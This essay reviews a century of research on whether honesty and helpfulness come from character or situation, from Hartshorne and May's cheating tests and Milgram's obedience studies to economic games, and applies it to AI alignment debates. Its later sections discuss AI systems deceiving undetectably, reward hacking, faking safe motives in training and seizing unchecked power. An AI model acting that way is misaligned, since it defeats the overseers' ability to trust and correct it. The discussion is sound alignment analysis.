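People who have internalised a norm, or who have an unusually strong drive to help, should behave better than others in many different settings. If honesty is a fixed part of a person's character, for example, we should be able to predict how honest a clerk would be as mayor from his record as a clerk. Psychologists have been testing this idea for about a century, beginning with schoolchildren.

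### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

Many American schools in the 1920s drilled pupils in virtues such as honesty, assuming that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest everywhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this assumption in a large research project published between 1928 and 1930. Fairchild (2006) reports that 10,865 pupils spent an average of four hours each on the tests of deceit.

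In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions, and the researchers secretly copied their papers before returning the originals with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. Other pupils had to do puzzles with their eyes shut. One puzzle was so hard that the chance of solving it three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, and numbered the boxes to tell who had kept the dime. They tested lying partly by asking pupils whether they had cheated.

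Pupils who cheated on one test were often honest on another. The average correlation between different tests of deceit was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, a pupil in the more honest half on one test has only about a 57% chance of being in the more honest half on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait. According to their "doctrine of specificity", a child's behaviour depends on the situation, what she has learned in similar situations, and whether she understands the implications of what she is doing.

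The second and third of these are facts about the child, so the doctrine doesn't explain behaviour by present circumstances alone. A girl may believe that taking someone's money is wrong but see nothing wrong with changing her answers when she marks her own test. She would look inconsistent to the researchers even if she never broke a rule she believed in. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that few of these children had internalised a general norm of honesty, but much weaker evidence that they had internalised no norms at all.

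### How averaging raises a correlation

A single test is also a poor measure of a child's honesty. She may cheat because the questions are unusually hard, or stay honest because she is sitting at the front. Combining the results of several tests reduces the effect of such chance circumstances.

Suppose that each score reflects the child's usual honesty plus something particular to that occasion. If single tests correlate at r, usual honesty accounts for a share r of the variation in scores. When we add up k tests, the variation due to usual honesty grows with k², because it affects every test in the same direction. The variation due to accidents grows only with k, because they partly cancel out. The correlation between two sets of k tests is therefore:

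R = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine tests and an r of 0.23, this gives 2.07/2.84, or 0.73.

| Tests combined | Correlation with another set of the same size | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Hartshorne and May's tests of helpfulness show the same effect in real data. J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues pointed out in 1983 that pairs of these tests correlated at only about 0.2 on average, but five of them combined correlated at about 0.6 with a child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

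The last column of the table shows the limit of this method. Even an endless series of tests could not raise the correlation with one new test above 0.48, the square root of 0.23. We could know exactly how honest a boy usually is and still often be wrong about whether he will keep the dime. William Fleeson similarly argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that personality traits predict people's typical behaviour over long periods very well, but not what they do at a given moment.

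We can't tell from a person's stable average behaviour whether it is innate, internalised or dependent on circumstances. A child may be reliably honest because of her temperament, because of norms she has internalised, or because she has the same strict teacher every day.

### From one game to another

Adults are fairly consistent across economic games. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who gave more in the dictator game also tended to contribute more in the public goods game and to send and return more in the trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to send back. Decisions made about four months apart correlated as strongly as decisions in different games. The researchers called this general willingness to benefit others at one's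 own expense the "cooperative phenotype".

Cooperative players were no more willing than others to pay to punish people who broke a norm. If a single internalised norm produced both cooperation and punishment, cooperative players should have been more willing to punish. Punishing others may therefore be a weaker sign of commitment to a norm than it seems, or people may internalise the duty to cooperate separately from the duty to enforce it.

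Some of the consistency may come from the games themselves. They all involve small sums of money and a researcher who will see the results, and someone who misunderstands one game may misunderstand the next. It is therefore important to know whether generous players are also generous outside the games.

### From games to life outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested this with 363 people in London. Participants played seven games on one day and came back on another for an unrelated task. As they left with their pay in notes and coins, a research assistant asked each of them for a favour or a donation. Among those asked, 88% agreed to help carry two boxes to the basement and 70% lent their phone. The share who donated when asked was 58% for a children's charity, 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for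 the laboratory's own research fund.

People's decisions in different games mostly correlated with each other but hardly predicted their behaviour outside the games. Only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and outside behaviour was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. However, only about 50 people faced each situation, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a weak one.

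The wider literature suggests a weak link between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory. The published version of the study, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that this meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.14, and that fewer than 40% of the correlations were statistically significant. The true average may be even lower if researchers tended not to publish studies that found no link.

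The link is weak partly because both measures are noisy. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's everyday prosocial behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, also found stronger links after combining decisions, though not for every game. Their study relied on self-reported donations, commuting and environmental behaviour, which people who like to think of themselves as kind may exaggerate.

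Another reason is that the games differ so much from ordinary life. In the first of their two papers, Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the dictator game more like a charity collection, step by step. They replaced the student recipient with someone in real need, had participants earn the money, and had them decide face to face. They then compared giving in each version with what the same people gave to a woman collecting for charity on a university square. The correlation rose sharply as the game became more realistic. But these changes did not help the game predict who would click on a link about volunteering a few weeks later, which is consistent with Hartshorne and May's findings.

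It is also unclear which behaviour the games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 articles in leading economics journals and found that they linked the games to 46 different settings, including tipping, taxation, military action and the choice of tattoos. With so many settings, researchers can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the game was never meant to apply to that one.

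### Personality and prosocial behaviour

Personality questionnaires predict cooperation in games only modestly. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined the available studies and found correlations between −0.18 and 0.26, depending on the trait. A correlation of 0.26 means the trait accounts for about 7% of the differences in behaviour. A smaller meta-analysis of 15 experiments, *Personality and prosocial behavior* (2019), linked prosocial behaviour to agreeableness and openness but not to the other three "Big Five" personality traits.

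Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait can affect behaviour only where the situation gives people an opportunity to act on it. The most important opportunity was the chance to exploit someone. A greedy person and a fair one may both pay their share when cheats lose money, and differ only when cheating is safe. Personality should therefore matter least in what psychologists call "strong situations", where circumstances push everyone in the same direction.

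### Milgram's obedience experiments

The most famous example of a strong situation is the series of experiments Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961. He told volunteers that they were helping to study the effect of punishment on memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled and protested.

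Milgram also ran many variations, mostly with 40 new volunteers each.

| Variation | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer does another part of the task | 92.5% |
| The victim is in the next room | 65% |
| The same, in an ordinary office building instead of at Yale | 47.5% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer has to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
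| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two other supposed volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |
| The volunteer chooses the strength of the shocks | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |

Milgram recruited the volunteers for these variations in much the same way, so differences in character can't plausibly explain why obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5%. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* lists his work, along with Hartshorne and May's, among four studies that some philosophers use to argue that situations determine behaviour more than character does. Another is John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 experiment, in which trainee clergymen passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late.

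But the variations also suggest that the volunteers' own motives mattered. Obedience fell when the victim was closer, perhaps because his distress triggered an innate reaction, and when other people refused, which changed what seemed acceptable. When volunteers could choose the strength of the shocks, almost none chose severe ones. Most evidently did not want to hurt the victim, and the situation determined whether they acted on that reluctance or on their wish to cooperate with the experimenter.

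For ethical reasons, later researchers have repeated only part of the procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. 70% of his participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) reported that 90% of 80 people in Poland went as far as they were asked, also about 150 volts. These results make it unlikely that Milgram's volunteers were unusually obedient. They don't show how many people would continue to 450 volts today, although most of Milgram's volunteers who passed 150 volts went on to the end.

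Some volunteers may have continued because they suspected a trick. In Milgram's follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful and real, and another 24% said they had thought the shocks probably were. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed his records and found that people who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. But by the time of the survey, people who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. Charles Sheridan and Richard King (1972) avoided the problem by having students give real shocks to a puppy, and 20 of the 26 continued to the end.

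Researchers also disagree about whether the volunteers were obeying orders. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that they continued because they believed in the scientific purpose of the experiment. When a volunteer resisted, the experimenter first asked him to continue, then appealed to the needs of the experiment, and finally said that he had no other choice. In Burger's study, nobody continued after hearing this last sentence, which was the clearest order, but only people who had already resisted three times heard it. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) therefore gave different people different prompts in a milder online task, and appeals to science worked better than orders. Choosing unpleasant adjectives on a screen is very different from shocking a screaming man, but the explanation also fits the low obedience in the office building and the collapse in obedience when two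 experimenters disagreed.

If they are right, many of the volunteers were following a norm of helping with worthwhile research, and the strong situation brought one norm into conflict with another rather than replacing their norms with fear of authority.

### Why there is no fixed share for person and situation

There is no general answer to how much of prosocial behaviour comes from the person and how much from the situation, because the shares depend on which situations are compared. Milgram's experiments are an example. If each volunteer scores 1 for continuing to 450 volts and 0 for stopping, the difference between the version at Yale (65% continued) and the one in the office building (47.5%) accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores among the volunteers in those two versions. The difference between the version in which someone else gave the shocks (92.5%) and the one in which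 two others refused (10%) accounts for about 68%.

How much people appear to differ also depends on who is studied. A researcher who tested only obedient soldiers would find small differences between people, while one who also tested committed pacifists would find large ones. Heritability estimates likewise depend on which people are included.

The remaining 97% in the first comparison combines lasting differences in character with mood, chance and doubts about the shocks, because each volunteer took part only once. Milgram would have had to test the same people repeatedly to separate these influences, but nobody who knew that the shocks were fake could take part again in the same way.

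In daily life, people also choose many of their situations. A woman who knows that she finds it hard to refuse a corrupt boss may look for a different job. Her good record would then be due partly to her character and partly to the absence of temptation, and no one could calculate how much each contributed.

Some people are consistent in how they decide even though their behaviour varies. In the traffic light experiments, some participants waited at a red light only when enough others did. Someone like this might wait on Monday and go through on Tuesday because fewer people around her were waiting. A test that counted only her actions would score her as inconsistent, although she followed the same rule on both days.

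## What AI alignment researchers infer from the evidence

Someone who waits at red lights only when most other people do will look law-abiding as long as she lives among law-abiding people. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, face the same difficulty, because a system may behave well in every test but badly once nobody can correct it. They worry most about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because people might be unable to punish it or switch it off.

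Some alignment researchers look to humans for help. In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are the best evidence on how values form. They reasoned that everyone who cares about a friend shows that some process can produce such care, so researchers should find out how it works before theorising about hypothetical machines. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference talk, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others.

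What AI designers should copy from humans depends on where human decency mainly comes from. If it comes from innate drives, designers may have to build something similar into a machine. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* favours this approach and recommends studying how the hard-wired part of the brain sets goals for the part that learns. If decency comes from upbringing, good examples and correction might be enough. If it comes from living among equals who can punish bad behaviour, it may not carry over to a machine that has no equals.

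### Do rules that usually pay become moral principles?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, debated this question with Steven Byrnes online in 2024. Barnett argues that in a prosperous society at peace, people usually do better by helping others than by hurting them, even if they are psychopaths. A thief risks prison, while someone with a job earns money by doing something other people want. He thinks most people learn this and come to hold it as a moral principle, not just as practical advice, so they don't turn on each other as soon as circumstances change. Over a longer period, though, changed circumstances lead people to adopt new principles. If killing animals for food became illegal and taboo, he expects that most people would come to think it wrong.

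Byrnes objected that most useful rules never become moral ones. People usually mark their place in a book, for example, but feel no guilt about leaving out the bookmark if the book is too fragile. Driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, yet he started without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. He concluded that people have an innate drive to notice norms, adopt them and take pride in following them, especially when this would impress people they admire. Without such a drive, he argued, they would learn only to recognise when they can cheat safely. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he added that someone who gains by cooperating in 95% of situations won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%.

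The driving example is weak, because the rule Byrnes learned applied only to children and he never broke it. The shoes and the bookmark are better examples. Barnett accepted that usefulness alone doesn't make a rule moral, and suggested that people moralise the rules that others teach them to see in moral terms. These may tend to be the rules that earn people trust, since it is safer to leave your belongings with a neighbour who thinks theft is wrong than with one who merely finds it unprofitable.

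The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns why moral teaching works on people at all. Byrnes attributes this to an innate social drive. That basic claim is fairly safe, because even Heyes, who denies that people inherit a special mechanism for norms, accepts that they inherit a stronger response to social rewards. Byrnes's more specific claim, that people innately take pride in following norms, is much less safe.

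Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment gives Barnett's account some support, because participants remained more generous after cooperation had stopped benefiting them, though only until the session ended. The people who waited at a meaningless red light fit Byrnes's account better, because they had never gained anything by waiting there. But they had spent their lives in societies where following rules usually benefits people.

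Byrnes also argues that if incentives were enough to create moral principles, psychopaths would acquire them, since they live under the same laws as everyone else. He writes that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others only make them better at faking empathy. This evidence is less clear than he suggests. Callous children often learn poorly from punishment, so Barnett could reply that psychopaths never properly learned the rules. There has also been little good research on treatment.

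Byrnes and Barnett also discussed how far concern for others extends. Byrnes asked whether a man who first opposes genocide to fit in with his friends, and then writes to politicians about Myanmar, is acting selfishly. Barnett thought such concern is usually genuine, but that few people would make a large sacrifice for distant strangers, because people care mostly about themselves, their families, friends and tribe. A machine that copied this pattern exactly might treat all of humanity as distant strangers.

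### Can institutions replace good motives?

If Barnett is right, good laws might restrain AI systems much as they restrain people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes argues that laws work only because nearly everyone values following norms in itself. Otherwise, the people who guard the weapons, count the votes and collect the taxes could conspire to rob everyone else. He estimates that about 99% of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, which is enough to keep the other 1% under control. If AI systems without this motivation held many of these positions, the rules would have to work even if every official were a potential traitor. Byrnes thinks no society has ever had rules like that.

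The contrast between Boston and Muscat supports part of this argument, because the same formal institution succeeded or failed depending on people's norms. But the estimate that 99% of people follow norms whatever others do is far too high, since fewer than a quarter of participants did so in the traffic light experiments.

Human societies may therefore depend on a minority who hold firm norms and a majority who follow those norms conditionally. In simulations by Odouard and colleagues, a few agents who had internalised norms led everyone to cooperate more. This suggests that a society could cope with many members who hadn't internalised them, but not that it could cope if those members were also far more powerful than the rest, the case that worries Byrnes most.

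### Kindness as an accident of evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, doubt that human kindness will appear in machines by itself. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), offers a guess about where it came from. Our ancestors needed to predict which companions were friends and which would betray them. Brains are complicated, but each ancestor could use their own as a model of someone else's by imagining being in that person's place. In doing so, they came to feel some of what they imagined the other person feeling. That may be why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe.

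An AI system doesn't start with a human body or brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that expecting kindness from it is a mistake, like expecting a robot arm to be full of blood because human arms need it. They also doubt that we could raise an AI like a child, because the effects of human culture depend on the particular brains that people have.

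They also think that culture could easily have gone differently. In their view, the belief that all souls are equal before God played a large part in ending most slavery, and without it people might not have come to believe in universal equality. Differences between societies in how people treat strangers suggest that the scope of kindness depends partly on history. But people in every society studied showed some concern for others, so these differences are weak evidence that kindness itself depends on luck.

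The story about predicting rivals is also uncertain. If concern for others grew out of parental care, as some of the research on mice suggests, its origins are much older than primate politics. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for earlier roots. Either origin would support their main point, since an AI system has no evolutionary history of raising infants. But a trait that arose by accident isn't necessarily hard to copy. Byrnes agrees that machines won't develop human-like social drives by themselves, but he hopes programmers can build them in once they understand how those drives work.

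*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic, proposing that people constantly simulate what others would want and that this simulation itself makes it feel good to satisfy those wants. If so, an AI system that became better at simulating people might also become kinder. The evidence on callous children counts against this, because they understand other people's intentions but have little concern for other people's distress. Yoshida and Man's experiment also counts against it, because their artificial agents learned to share only when their partner's state affected their own.

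### Does honesty depend on a slim chance of being caught?

Even if programmers could copy human social drives, those drives might keep people honest only because other people can catch dishonesty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers this through an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist about what he calls Approval Reward, the proposed innate pleasure in being liked or admired.

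The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly pursue status. A superintelligence with that motive might brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The pessimist also uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because he could be caught, even if it is unlikely. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would never picture being caught. The desire for approval would then keep people honest only among others of similar power.

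The optimist answers that people also want to be a certain kind of person. Some try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire. They don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them, so this can't be an ordinary plan to win admiration.

The pessimist replies that such pride may last for a while but needs real approval and a real risk of exposure to sustain it, because people deteriorate when isolated or given unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if people need occasional correction, engineers might be able to remove that need from a machine.

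The pessimist argues that if a machine's sense of right and wrong keeps adjusting to feedback, the machine will eventually face situations in which the feedback no longer matches what its designers meant. If it stops adjusting, its old reactions will fit less well as the world and its own understanding change. The optimist does not solve this problem.

The optimist then reconsiders Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, so he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval. The optimist adds that fear of being caught is no substitute for kindness, because a ruthless machine with that fear would wait until it had a very good plan.

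Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. Someone who becomes honest to please a person he admires may learn only to seem honest, because that wins the same approval. Someone who hates being confused and loves to understand things may come to admire people who share the truth, and then take pride in being one of them. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI, though he calls it convoluted and admits that it may appeal to him partly because it resembles his own temperament.

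A simple calculation separates the two motives. Suppose that someone gains g by cheating, has a probability p of being caught, and loses L if she is. Let h be the value she places on honesty itself. She stays honest if:

pL + h > g

If cheating would bring a woman €100 and exposure would cost her €100,000, fear of exposure is enough to keep her honest as long as p, the chance of being caught, is more than one in a thousand. If p falls to one in a million, her expected loss is only 10 cents, and she stays honest only if honesty is worth at least €99.90 to her. Power also raises g, the gain from cheating. If she values honesty at €200, she would turn down €100 but might still take €1 million. So even a motive that doesn't depend on being caught could fail if the temptation grew large enough.

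The human evidence contradicts the strongest version of the pessimist's argument. In the experiments on private lying, people passed up most of the money they could have gained by lying. But the sums were small, and participants went back to lives in which their reputation mattered. Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets increased the longer they stayed in New York, and in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power for long. Both results are consistent with norms needing occasional reinforcement. Lee Kuan Yew's example is weak evidence because he still had to win elections.

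Byrnes's introspection is also weak evidence, because people may deceive themselves about wanting status, though he argues in *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much* that genes could hardly specify a desire for status in particular. People can clearly keep behaving well when the risk of being caught is very low, but nobody knows whether they would if they also had nothing to fear from anyone for the rest of their lives.

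### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

A superintelligence that obeyed its owner could give a person that kind of power. In 2026, two writers on AI risk debated whether it would be worse for one or a few people to control such a system or for many people to have their own. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's, and then published the final versions.

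One researcher argued that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them and answered to fewer people. One of his examples was the contrast between King Leopold's rule in Belgium and his rule in the Congo. He also argued that people whom a ruler doesn't need can be in even greater danger than those he exploits, so they wouldn't be safe just because a ruler had superintelligent machines to do the work. The early United States, for example, had little use for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land. A ruler might also impose his religion on everyone, or demand an AI adviser that always agreed with him. If several such rulers competed, those who spent the most on ordinary people would fall behind.

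His opponent thought that completely secure power would improve most people. He argued that much of the cruelty and many of the famines under past rulers happened because those rulers feared being overthrown and killed, needed their subjects' labour and relied on advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Over decades or centuries, honest advice and criticism might also make the ruler wiser. The opponent still put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. He preferred that risk to giving many people systems that could invent new weapons.

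Research on people supports part of his case, because generosity seems to be common when it is easy. Societies differed little in how much children shared when sharing required no sacrifice, and people usually granted small requests from those around them.

But people can behave badly without feeling threatened. The diplomats with unpaid tickets had secure jobs and nothing to fear from the police, and they still blocked other people's driveways. The leaders in Bendahan's experiment took more when they had more power, although they had no coup to fear. Neither case tests how people behave when they lose nothing by being kind, because the diplomats saved time and the leaders made money. However rich the world became, a ruler might still want things that he could get only by making others worse off, such as higher status than everyone else or the humiliation of his enemies. A ruler who had to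 fight his way to power would also not be a typical person.

Another reader objected that comfort could make a ruler complacent. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for, and faced difficulties only on request, probably wouldn't grow up to be wise. This is speculation too, but it shows how much the hopeful case depends on the ruler wanting to improve. Both debaters would prefer that nobody build such a system, or that it follow human morality instead of any one person's orders.

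### Learning from text and learning from reward

How well these comparisons apply to AI depends on how a system learns. Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that humans learn very differently. Learning that a certain word comes next makes the model more likely to produce that word, whereas a person who hears a word doesn't automatically say it. People copy others because they want to, and they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does.

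Language models can pick up kind behaviour from text without any innate drive to be kind. Byrnes thinks this is why they generally seem nice, since most people who write kindly aren't secretly planning to betray the reader.

In reward training, by contrast, the system tries actions, and training strengthens those that score well. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that this tends to make a system ruthless. A reward for making people happy could lead it to drug them, and a penalty for lying could teach it only to avoid being caught. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it would not feel that it ought to queue, or feel sorry for the man if he looked sad.

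The two kinds of system overlap, because developers also train language models with rewards. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that about 99% of such models' abilities came from imitation. In an example that he partly made up, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a hard mathematical problem from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1%, and rewards then raise it to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement. But a user would notice the gain from rewards far more, so the example doesn't show that reward training matters little.

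Byrnes expects reward training to erode the niceness that models get from text. Rewarding kind answers can't distinguish a reliably kind model from one that is kind only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Rewarding success on difficult tasks may then favour cheating, and he cites users' reports that newer models lied and cheated more. One reader replied that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals even as rewards make it more capable. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily get a model to act out human ideas such as "harmless", but doubts that this is a safe basis for superintelligence. The evidence on people can't settle this dispute, because people don't learn kindness by predicting billions of pages of text.

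### Where the comparison with people fails

Copying a human drive into a machine might not reproduce the effects it has in people. Byrnes worries that a powerful system with only Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding, might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. A sympathetic person lacks the power to do that and usually doesn't want to, because other motives and other people restrain her. The system might also misdirect its sympathy. People care about teddy bears and ignore the suffering of enemies, and a machine could make either mistake on a vast scale.

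In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people with a built-in love of ants. These people risk their lives to kill an anteater, but when ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, they don't know whether to act. A drive tied to particular signs of danger can be very strong and still miss most of what matters to those it is meant to protect. Evolution could leave human parents with an imperfect reaction to crying because relatives, experience and culture help fill the gaps.

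People also grow up slowly, in human bodies, among others of roughly equal strength. An AI system may share none of these conditions, so designers can't assume that the same drive would develop the same way. But they have some choices that parents lack. Byrnes suggests that they could leave spite out of the system and decide whose approval it values.

AI designers may not need to copy human motives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that a system's motives can be quite alien as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually encounters. This standard is much easier to meet than reproducing human goodness, but it is still hard to check. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and that it might pretend to have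 safe motives during training.
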